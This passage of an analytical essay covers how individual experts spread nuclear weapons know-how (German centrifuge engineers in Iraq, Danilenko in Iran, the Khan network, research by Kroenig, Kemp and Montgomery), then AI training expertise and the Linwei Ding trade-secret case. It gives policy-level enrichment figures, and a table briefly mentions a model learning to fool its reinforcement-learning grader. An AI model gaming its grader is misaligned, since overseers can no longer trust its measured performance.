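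It is uncertain how soon this work would have given Iraq a bomb. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, judges that Iraq was still a few years from a working plant. Iraq's declared goal was 1,000 centrifuges making 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one bomb every two and a half years at 25 kg per weapon. It said it had planned to start the plant in 1994. The ISIS history suggests that by the mid-1990s Iraq could probably have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several weapons a year. By Iraq's own figures, even two a year would have needed 5,000 centrifuges. Since the factory was far behind schedule and the first cascade did not exist, Albright's earlier, more cautious estimate is easier to believe.

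Iran is a rough comparison: it had drawings but no resident experts, and took twelve years to put gas into a centrifuge. Iraq received its drawings in 1988 and was testing single machines by 1990. The Germans' visits are one obvious explanation for the difference, but Iraq also spent far more. It put more than $1 billion into at least five methods of enrichment and bought modern machine tools. In 1989 it sent about 20 people for training at Interatom, a German company that made cascades for URENCO, while Iran had three researchers on the project.

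A second comparison comes from within Iraq, where another team worked on electromagnetic separation from the early 1980s. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and later largely declassified it, so the team had plenty of published information. It did much of the design work itself. After about nine years it had made roughly 1.3 kg of enriched uranium, nearly all of it far below weapons grade, but still more than the centrifuge team had made. The Germans had helped the centrifuge team progress quickly, but the Gulf War began before that team could produce enriched uranium.

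#### How it ended

Colleagues at MAN knew early on. In September 1988 Stemmler asked one of them for centrifuge documents or parts and told him the customer was Iraq or Iran. The colleague refused, tried to talk him out of it, and then said they should forget the meeting had taken place. Someone seems to have told the authorities, because in July 1989 German police questioned Busse, Stemmler and Hinze for a day before releasing them without charge. According to Hinze, the police mostly wanted to know whether the firm had filed the right export forms. Schaab made his most important deliveries after this questioning.

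Like the Dutch in Khan's case, the German authorities had a warning but apparently no clear picture of what the engineers were passing on.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 brought an embargo and then the war. Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995 led Iraq to reveal how much Busse and Stemmler had done, but by then both men had died. Schaab already had a minor conviction for exporting rotors. He fled to Brazil in 1996 and spent 15 months in jail there. A Brazilian court refused to extradite him, and he later returned to Germany. In 1999 the Munich court sentenced him to five years for treason, but it counted each month in the Brazilian jail as three, so he went free.

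Schaab long maintained that he was helping Stemmler set up a university laboratory. But in exportcontrols.info's *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, he wrote that the gas centrifuge had obviously been the topic of a 1989 meeting with the Iraqis. His sentence was light, though heavier than most suppliers received. In ISIS's *German Companies Deliveries to Areas of Tension*, Schaab's defence lawyer recalls that most German criminal cases over such exports ended in dismissal.

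Iraq may not have been the three men's only customer. Fitzpatrick reports that they also helped Brazil's enrichment programme.

### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian specialist in the physics of explosions, worked for about three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, one of the Soviet Union's two nuclear weapons laboratories. He was also an expert in using explosions to turn carbon into tiny diamonds, a civilian technique he tried to turn into a business after leaving the laboratory.

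In November 2011 the IAEA reported that a foreign expert with a background in nuclear weapons had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. He was ostensibly there to help set up a plant for making nanodiamonds, and he also lectured on explosions. The agency saw strong indications that his expertise had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives that could be used in a nuclear weapon. It did not name him, but newspapers soon did. The agency described advice and lectures, and did not accuse him of bringing stolen drawings.

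Danilenko told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that he was not a nuclear physicist or the founder of Iran's nuclear programme, and that his work had concerned diamonds. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, found that explanation credible. The explanation doesn't quite answer the IAEA's point, because even if Danilenko taught only diamond-making, his students could have applied the physics to a weapon.

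If he did help, it was with one part of a bomb. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work on a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, but the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. No country is known to have prosecuted him.

### The exodus that did not happen

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments expected many more cases like Danilenko's. Thousands of weapons scientists had lost most of their income, and some went months without pay. In late 1992 Russian security officers stopped a group of missile engineers at a Moscow airport who were about to fly to North Korea. The engineers came from the Makeyev bureau in the Urals, which had designed missiles for Soviet submarines. Published accounts disagree about the size of the group.

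Although the officers stopped these engineers, the knowledge may still have reached North Korea. North Korea later displayed the Musudan, a missile that many analysts think derives from one of the bureau's designs. Other engineers may have got through, or North Korea may have obtained drawings or whole missiles.

The United States and its allies responded by paying scientists to stay. They and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. The United States also ran similar programmes of its own.

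For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists in the early 2000s. About one in five said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Deborah Ball, puts the figure at 21%, or about 126 people. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing. Experience of weapons research did not make scientists more willing.

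Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied. Ball and Gerber found that grant-holders were less willing to work in such countries and concluded that Western assistance was effective. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because those who won grants were probably better scientists with better contacts, and so had less reason to leave. The unsuccessful applicants are the natural comparison group, but there were only about 72. Respondents could also say they would consider a job without committing to anything, and few can have had an actual offer.

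Carrigan is more sceptical of the grants. She points out that American government reports found slow progress in re-employing the scientists, yet there was no mass departure to hostile states. Many did emigrate, but to the West. The two findings are compatible, since a modest grant may have been enough to keep a scientist at home even if it did not lead to a permanent job. But they also fit a simpler explanation, that few states were trying to hire foreigners.

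Carrigan finds that countries that succeed in building nuclear weapons almost always use their own scientists, some of them trained abroad, and hardly ever recruit foreigners for important work. In South Africa, for example, five laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. While Western governments worried about Russians going to Iran, Russia was training hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

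Khan and Qian both fit her pattern because they learned abroad and then went home. The three Germans in Iraq do not fit it, though Iraq never completed a weapon.

In a chapter on Soviet biological weapons specialists, the National Academies note that the scientists had reason to stay, because the likely customers for their skills offered backward research conditions. But the workforce was so large that the National Academies still expected some to leave.

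### Why the known cases mislead

Most of the known transfers came to light years later, often by accident, so the number in history books does not reliably show how often they happened.

| Person | Transfers began | Became public | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941 | 1950 | Decoded Soviet cables |
| Qian | 1955 | Never secret | |
| Busse, Stemmler and Schaab | 1988 | Partly in 1990, more fully from 1995 | Press and police inquiries, then a defection |
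| Danilenko | About 1996 | 2011 | Intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA |
| Khan, as a seller | 1987 | 2003–04 | Inspections, informants and Libya's disclosures |

If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, inspectors would not have searched Iraq, and the three Germans might still be unknown. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* (1998) records that even after years of searching, the IAEA remained uncertain how much outside help Iraq had received. A machine Iraq had ordered for making rotors reached Jordan in July 1991 and stayed there unnoticed until November 1995, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). The ISIS history mentions a suspicion that another MAN employee gave documents to Schaab, who denies it. Nobody has publicly identified such an employee.

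Both sides of a successful transfer usually want to keep it secret. According to exportcontrols.info, German suppliers told researchers that they had feared retaliation for helping Iraq, and that in the 1990s they feared Iraq would punish them for talking.

Failures are hard to count for a different reason, which is that few people record them. The European expert who spent about ten years in Libya without getting a centrifuge to work is known only because Libya opened its files. Stemmler recommended a missile specialist, Karl Otto Brauer, who visited Iraq in February 1989. The Iraqis decided not to hire him, and historians would probably not know about the visit if investigators had not been looking into Stemmler.

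Successful transfers that stay secret make the practice look rarer than it is. The typical transfer also looks more effective than it is, because an engineer who goes abroad and achieves nothing rarely gets a trial or a biography. Nobody knows how large either error is, so the famous cases are a poor guide to what the next engineer to leave will accomplish.

Carrigan studies countries instead of individuals, which avoids choosing engineers for their fame. But she bases her rule that successful states rely on their own people mainly on programmes that succeeded, so it cannot show how many others hired foreigners and failed. Statistical studies of nuclear assistance can include the failures, though they also rely on records that omit whatever stayed secret.

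## What research says about the value of one expert, 1995–2026

Carrigan's work on nuclear workforces is part of a longer academic debate about how much know-how matters to a weapons programme and how it spreads between countries. Researchers in this debate have interviewed bomb designers and compared the histories of whole programmes, but none has measured what a single engineer adds, so their results apply to Khan only indirectly.

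### Whether the skill could be lost

The argument began with disarmament. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, two Edinburgh sociologists, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), disputed the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of the skill would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

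The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarised research based partly on interviews at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

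The rest of the evidence was historical. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated. Soviet scientists had Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb but still took four years to copy it. That was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it, and the British took even longer than the Soviets.

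These comparisons probably make tacit knowledge look more important than it was. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, and its uranium supply limited the pace no matter what its designers knew. The interviewees also had a reason to stress that nobody could replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves said that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device, put together fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts, which is roughly what South Africa had done.

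Later work treats the loss of skill as one part of a larger process. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills and institutions, and argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling all three.

### Where programmes train their people

Carrigan argues that the experienced people in a new programme are mostly the country's own scientists, trained abroad. She bases this partly on South Africa. Waldo Stumpf, a former head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, told her that the country sent students overseas for postgraduate training in the early 1960s. The board sent Stumpf himself to Karlsruhe, where he worked on a West German reactor. Carrigan sees the same pattern in the early years of nearly every successful programme, including those of Britain, France and China.

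On this view, nuclear know-how usually spreads through trainees whose hosts have invited them. Carrigan therefore wants IAEA members to report to the agency who is going where to train, and wants export controls to focus more on knowledge. Khan would not have appeared in such reports, because Pakistan's government had not sent him to learn about centrifuges.

Ahmad Shariati, a physicist at Alzahra University in Tehran, objected to Carrigan's proposals. In *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* (2008), he pointed out that she had published the rule about wearing gloves when assembling centrifuges, which made her own example of tacit knowledge explicit. Stopping such knowledge from spreading would therefore require controls on books, journals and conferences as well as training. He also noted that the Iranians had worked out the rule for themselves, and controls on the movement of knowledge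 do not stop people from producing it at home.

He put the argument in terms of three probabilities for a given country:

- K(T), that it has the knowledge and technology to make a nuclear weapon before year T
- H(T), that it has a weapon before year T
- U(T), that it uses one before year T

Restricting foreign study lowers K, but K still rises with the world's general level of technology, and Shariati expects it to approach 1. H and U depend heavily on regional tensions, which can fall. He concludes that governments should try to reduce those tensions, and cites South Africa, which gave up its weapons after its conflicts had eased.

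Shariati made Carrigan's proposal sound more drastic than it was. She asked for better records and tighter export controls, and did not call for censoring libraries. He also conceded that countries would produce the knowledge "with some delay", and a delay of several years can matter a great deal to a neighbour. But he identified a real weakness in her case, since she did not estimate how long the delay would be.

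In *Tacit Knowledge Networks and Nuclear Energy Aspirants*, Baxter (2026) extends research on training to countries that want nuclear power, with case studies from Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

### How much inexperience delays a programme

Michael Aaron Dennis took a position between these in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in 2013 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He called a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", and argued that a programme without it will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop.

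His most striking case is Livermore, which the United States founded in 1952. Its designers were given everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, one with an explosion so weak that it left the test tower standing. However, they had also chosen to make weapons completely unlike those of Los Alamos, from novel materials, so experienced designers might have failed too.

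Dennis also notes that Britain and the Soviet Union both drew on Klaus Fuchs. The Soviet Union had his documents, while Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Yet Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Having experts in person evidently could not make up for a smaller effort, although the comparison is weak evidence of how much Fuchs helped either country.

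A single expert seems to have mattered more for the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented at Berkeley. The Berkeley group published many papers on it, but other laboratories often could not build one without someone who had worked at Berkeley. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Like Zippe in Virginia, the graduate gave a well-equipped laboratory the one kind of experience it lacked.

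Dennis adds that such experience loses value over time. In the early days of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, and today's users need only learn to operate them. If the same happened to the machining of centrifuge parts, Khan's experience would have been worth more in 1976 than in 2000.

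Dennis is less convincing about Pakistan. He thinks the bomb design and highly enriched uranium that China supplied had minimal effect on Pakistan's speed, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. That may be true of the design, but supplied enriched uranium saves work even if the recipient does not understand how it was enriched. China's deliveries of partly enriched uranium gas would have spared Kahuta more than half the enrichment work for its first few weapons.

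### Counting the effect of foreign help

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tried to measure the value of outside help. He lists twelve countries that received what he calls sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000, meaning help with designing a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help with building a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Three of the twelve (25%), China, Israel and Pakistan, had acquired the bomb by 2000, compared with six of the 144 countries in his data that received no such help (about 4%).

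The comparison could mislead, because recipients tended to have more industry and more enemies than other countries. Kroenig therefore used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates a country's risk of acquiring the bomb in a given year if it does not already have it:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀ is the baseline risk, each x is a characteristic of the country, and each b is the weight of that characteristic. For assistance, x is 1 if the country has ever received any and 0 if it hasn't. The estimated b was 2.093, so assistance multiplied the risk by e^2.093, or about 8.1, which is the 711% increase Kroenig reports. The multiplier was 4.4 among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, and almost 13 when he matched recipients with similar countries that had received nothing.

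These figures are much less precise than they look. The standard error on the main estimate implies a 95% range of about 2 to 28. Kroenig acknowledges that the effect is no longer statistically significant if he drops any two of China, Israel and Pakistan, since that leaves only one successful recipient. In his model, domestic industry also has a larger effect than foreign help. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of a similar country that fell short.

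Khan's activities contribute little to Kroenig's 711% estimate. Kroenig counts Pakistan as a recipient from 1974 because of French and Chinese help, and excludes the Dutch and German designs because no government gave them to Pakistan. Iran, Libya and North Korea count as recipients of Pakistani help, but none of them had the bomb by 2000, so they can only have lowered the estimate. Iraq is included because of Italian help with plutonium, and the three German centrifuge engineers are not in the data. The 711% figure therefore does not measure the effect of an expert like Khan.

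Kroenig classifies Pakistan's exports as state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term". Albright's view that state sponsorship depended on the customer fits the evidence better. Kroenig may have softened his position. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's summary of his 2010 discussion with Albright, the network showed that states were no longer the only possible suppliers of nuclear assistance.

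Kroenig's model also treats all assistance alike, whether a country received a few drawings or a finished plant. The successful recipients had a great deal of in-person help. France built a reactor and a plutonium plant for Israel, trained Israeli scientists and let them watch French nuclear tests. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan, by his account, until the enrichment plant was fully running. He mentions tacit knowledge as one benefit to recipients, along with proven designs, lower costs and less time under foreign pressure, but the data cannot separate these benefits.

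The Carnegie summary mentions a failed sale that hints at what designs alone were worth. In 1989, Gotthard Lerch, who later worked on the Libyan order, offered centrifuge designs to the South African government, which already had its own method of enriching uranium and found the designs too expensive.

### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp asked what countries could do without the kind of help Kroenig studied. He concluded from twenty national histories that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge, which is the strongest challenge to the idea that Khan was indispensable. He adds that the machine needs no export-controlled materials, and that once-secret American and British government studies support his conclusion.

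According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces a passage from Kemp's article, which says that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for a bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, and cost perhaps as little as $20 million in 2014.

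Kemp estimates that countries that designed a simple centrifuge themselves took two years on average. Australia's project fits his account of small teams. It began with two engineers and had three to six researchers during its first three years. At Union Carbide, at most 15 people got a cascade running in 15 months, though they worked from the Soviet design.

Kemp told MIT News that existing controls would not have stopped the centrifuge programmes he studied. He wants governments to focus on the security threats and desire for status that lead states to want weapons, much as Shariati had proposed six years earlier. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* interprets this as a call for policy to rely less on restricting supply. It praises Kemp's research but doubts that it will settle a question that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

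If Kemp is right, Khan saved Pakistan time but was not necessary. The record partly supports this. Pakistan had started its centrifuge project before Khan joined, with physicists who could follow the published theory. A contractor in Iran made and spun modified P-2s within about a year of starting work, although Iran had by then spent years on the simpler P-1. The small British, American and Australian teams show that designing a centrifuge does not take many specialists.

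The case against Kemp is that building a working centrifuge is much easier than producing enough uranium for a bomb. At 1–2 SWU a year per centrifuge, his small plant would need 2,400 to 4,800 of them, or roughly 70 to 130 for each of three dozen technicians to build, and all of them would then have to keep running. Many countries in his study, including Sweden and Italy, did not build weapons, so their success with the design does not show that they could have built and run such a plant. Countries that start a centrifuge project are also likely to be those whose engineers think they can finish it.

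Iraq had little success working from published sources. Obeidi's team spent about a year on a machine of the type Beams had developed, got bad results, and changed course as soon as the German papers arrived. The team may have chosen the wrong publications, since Zippe's report described a better design.

Pakistan in 1976 was also a borderline case for Kemp's argument, because Union Carbide had judged in 1964 that it had no chance of succeeding without help, and Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s.

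Khan's laboratory enriched its first uranium after 20 months, so by Kemp's two-year average, his drawings saved only a few months in reaching that point. But Pakistan's workshops were much worse than Sweden's, so three years or more still seems a better guess for a Pakistani team working alone.

The simple machine would also have produced less. By later estimates, the centrifuge that Zippe described in print produced a little over 0.4 SWU a year, and Pakistan would have needed about 11,000 of them to enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year. If the roughly 4,000 machines at Kahuta in 1981 had been of Zippe's type, they would have taken nearly three years to enrich that much. Pakistan could probably have accepted that pace, since it did not test a weapon until 1998. So Khan was probably not necessary, but his designs did more than save time on the first prototype.

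### Whether Khan's designs slowed his customers down

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, goes further than Kemp. He has argued since 2005 that countries that receive nuclear technology will still struggle if they lack the experience to use it. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he claims that the Khan network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

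Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages: diffusion, when new users gain access to it; adoption, when they put it into production; integration, when they change their existing systems to fit it; and stabilisation, when other countries try to contain or reverse the result. Khan's network achieved diffusion, but Montgomery thinks it did badly at the later stages.

Pakistan had been planning a simple centrifuge with a single short rotor. Khan brought plans for a longer, more complicated machine that URENCO had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its own project and changed its enrichment plans to suit Khan's machine. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simple centrifuges.

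The six-year and two-year figures measure different achievements. Pakistan had a machine that enriched uranium by April 1978, so the six years presumably end when its engineers had a finished design, in about 1982. By then they had thousands of centrifuges, each more productive than Zippe's. Nobody knows how long they would have taken to reach the same total output with the simple design. Montgomery has good grounds for saying that Khan's plans made the early engineering harder, but he has not shown that they delayed the bomb.

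His account of Iran has a similar problem. He writes that Iran recognised the P-1 as a poor design but could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. But according to the IAEA, Iran's contractor had spun his shortened P-2s by 2003. Still, the broader point holds. Bad parts and a difficult design delayed Iran by years. Khan blamed the customers, saying the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

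Montgomery also argues that the network exposed its customers. They all used the same parts, so once intelligence agencies learned to recognise the parts, they could find the programmes. The United States and Britain knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. Knowledge of the design also helped whoever created Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges. A country that had quietly designed its own centrifuge would have been harder to detect and sabotage.

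This argument is persuasive for Libya, which ended up with nothing. Montgomery stresses that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not bring it forward. But the network's centrifuges helped end the freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme, and North Korea and Iran both went on to build large enrichment programmes. That outcome is hard to call a success for nonproliferation, even if both countries might have done as well without the network.

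Montgomery and Kroenig disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Kroenig's successful cases, governments built plants and sent specialists for years. Khan's customers, with the likely exception of North Korea, got mostly hardware and documents. Such help can leave a country dependent on a machine its engineers do not understand.

Montgomery also thinks that the countries most eager for help are often those least able to use it. He draws partly on the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that a programme's success depends heavily on how a state manages its scientists. Montgomery reports that highly personal regimes, apart from military ones, seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. Libya is the obvious example, and Braut-Hegghammer's interviews there support this view.

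Management does not fully explain why some programmes succeed, however. Montgomery describes Pakistan's programme as badly governed, with two rival organisations and almost no oversight of Khan, yet it succeeded. North Korea, where one leader holds more power than in almost any other state, has built several enrichment plants. Success may depend on whether a government protects its engineers and pays for their work over many years, which even a badly run state can do for a project it values enough.

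### Four recipients compared

The table shows the time from the first foreign designs or machines to the first cascade known to be working or, for North Korea, said to be working.

| | Pakistan | Iran | North Korea | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs and hardware received | Incomplete European drawings in 1975; equipment from European firms; uranium gas from China | P-1 drawings and a few parts in 1987; parts for 500 P-1s in 1994–96; P-2 drawings in 1996 | Nearly two dozen P-1s and P-2s, by Musharraf's account | P-1 documents in 1991; 20 complete P-1s and most parts for 200 more in 1997; P-2 parts, mainly from 2002 |
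| Help from experienced people | Khan, who ran the laboratory until 2001; Chinese technicians | 13 declared meetings with the network, 1994–99 | Coaching and visits to Pakistani plants, by Musharraf's account | A European expert until 1992; no practical training in running centrifuges |
| Existing industry and skills | Almost no suitable industry; a small group of physicists | Some industry and good graduates, but three researchers on the project until 1993 | Missile factories and a plutonium programme | Very little industry and few trained people |
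| Years to a working cascade | Under 6 | About 19 | At most 13, if transfers began in 1997 | None after almost 13 |

Libya's figure makes its progress look slower than it was, because its programme was nearly dormant in the early 1990s. But even six years after receiving complete machines in 1997, Libya had not finished a cascade of nine centrifuges, while Pakistan had installed thousands in the same length of time.

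Four cases are enough to disprove some general claims. Complete machines and a full set of P-1 drawings are not sufficient, since Libya had both and its programme still failed. A country can begin with almost no suitable industry, as Pakistan did, at least if foreign companies will sell it what it lacks. A slow start does not mean a programme will stay small, as Iran's record shows.

The research cannot show how much of Pakistan's lead over Iran was due to Khan. Pakistan had an expert who stayed, but it also had a large budget, an urgent fear of India, Chinese help, and access to European suppliers before governments tightened their controls. Any of these might account for several years of that lead. The effect of North Korea's coaching is just as hard to separate from the experience its engineers already had.

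All four countries also received foreign designs, so none shows what a similar country would have done without those designs. The independent programmes Kemp describes are the natural comparison, but several were in much richer countries that never built a bomb. The closest match would have been Pakistan's own simple centrifuge, but Pakistan gave it up for Khan's before anyone could find out how long it would take.

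## How AI training expertise moves between companies and countries, 2023–2026

Some officials and companies now worry about AI researchers much as the Dutch came to worry about Khan. They are concerned that people who train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, could take what they know to a rival just by changing jobs.

### What a person who trains models knows

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. During pretraining, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to make it better at predicting text from a huge collection of documents. During post-training, developers shape how the model uses that ability, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the software makes high-scoring ones more likely. The finished weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, but the knowledge of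 how to produce them is spread across people, code and documents.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights". Some of it can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, while a complete training system can take tens of thousands of lines of code. The same insight often exists in several forms, so the table below is only a rough guide.

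| Subject | Fits in a sentence | Needs code or documents | Needs practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which kinds of text are worth repeating | Filters and the exact mixture | Noticing that a batch of data is bad |
| Architecture | The idea behind a new component | A version that runs fast on particular chips | Guessing which changes will still help in a larger model |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward answers that a program can check | The tasks and the programs that grade them | Seeing that the model has learned to fool the grader |
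| Failed experiments | "We tried that and it stopped helping at scale" | Records of the results | Judging whether the idea deserves another try |
| Large training runs | Save progress often | Software that replaces failed chips and restarts the run | Deciding what to change when a run goes wrong |

Knowledge of failed experiments may be the most useful thing a researcher can pass on in conversation. A single large-scale test can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a new colleague who says the idea doesn't work can make the test unnecessary.

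Keeping a training run going on tens of thousands of chips used to depend heavily on engineers' practical experience. When Meta trained its OPT model on about 1,000 chips in 2022, engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Two years later, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware, but only three required substantial work from engineers, and software handled the rest. Within two years, Meta's staff had turned much of their practical skill into code, and Meta published a good deal about how they did it.

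### RAND's list of 44 routes

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 specialists in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security. Ten attended in person and the rest contributed separately. Drawing on their views and on published sources, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways someone could obtain a company's insights. They took most of these from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights and added six, largely because people can pass on an insight by talking or by letting someone see a screen. The additions include drawing information out of an employee in conversation and obtaining it from former employees.

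The specialists judged which routes were feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state with $1 billion and a thousand experienced people. They thought even the amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. They consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, planted job applicants and careless talk.

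A valuable insight can still be easy to leak. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses an attention mechanism simple enough that workshop participants thought someone could leak a similar idea at a party.

These ratings are opinions about what could happen. Each specialist gave a yes-or-no answer for each route, and RAND converted the totals into a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many specialists thought a route feasible, but it does not measure how often anyone has used it. People who accept an invitation to a security workshop may see more danger than their colleagues. The workshop took place before Linwei Ding's trial and xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li, so neither could have informed the ratings.

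RAND does not estimate how much damage the theft of any particular insight would do, but it notes one limit on that damage. A thief with a model's weights can run the model at once, whereas a thief with a training recipe needs enough compute, data and engineers to use it. Someone without them could still sell the recipe to a richer buyer, or use part of it to fix a specific weakness. The most worrying recipients are therefore the companies and states that can already train large models, which could apply the recipe to every model they train afterwards.

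Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more alarming argument in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a short conversation could convey many of the key secrets and that thousands of people had access to the most important ones. He also thought that only dozens of people at a company needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. This last point weakens the first, because if the details matter, a rival's engineers would still have to work them out after learning the idea in a short conversation.

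### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Press accounts also mention 500 or 1,000 files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* explains that the later indictment gave the number of files, while prosecutors at the trial gave the number of pages.

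The documents Ding took described Google's infrastructure for training AI models: its own chips, the software through which they communicate, and the system that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer. The charges did not concern the method for training any particular model.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated that November, which cited experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would seem to be at the office.

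In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

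Timing was central to the ruling. Ding applied to a government talent scheme in Shanghai in late 2023, months after he finished copying the files. Chhabria accepted that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). But the judge found no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. In June, however, he had written of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

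It is less clear whether the files helped anyone. Ding's lawyer said in his closing argument that for months his client "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence later argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

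The August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet when Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Perhaps the two remarks refer to different things, since Ding copied files for about a year but seems to have made little use of them. Chhabria gave him a year in prison minus a day, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

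The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding has appealed his remaining convictions.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that the department says gave Zhisuan seed money, and on three affiliates. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing and that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models. No public evidence shows that Zhisuan used Google's documents to build it. A start-up would have found it hard to use the documents on Google's own chips, because it would have had to design similar chips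 and find a manufacturer. The documents on graphics processors, which other companies can buy, might have been more useful.

### Xuechen Li and the limits of the law

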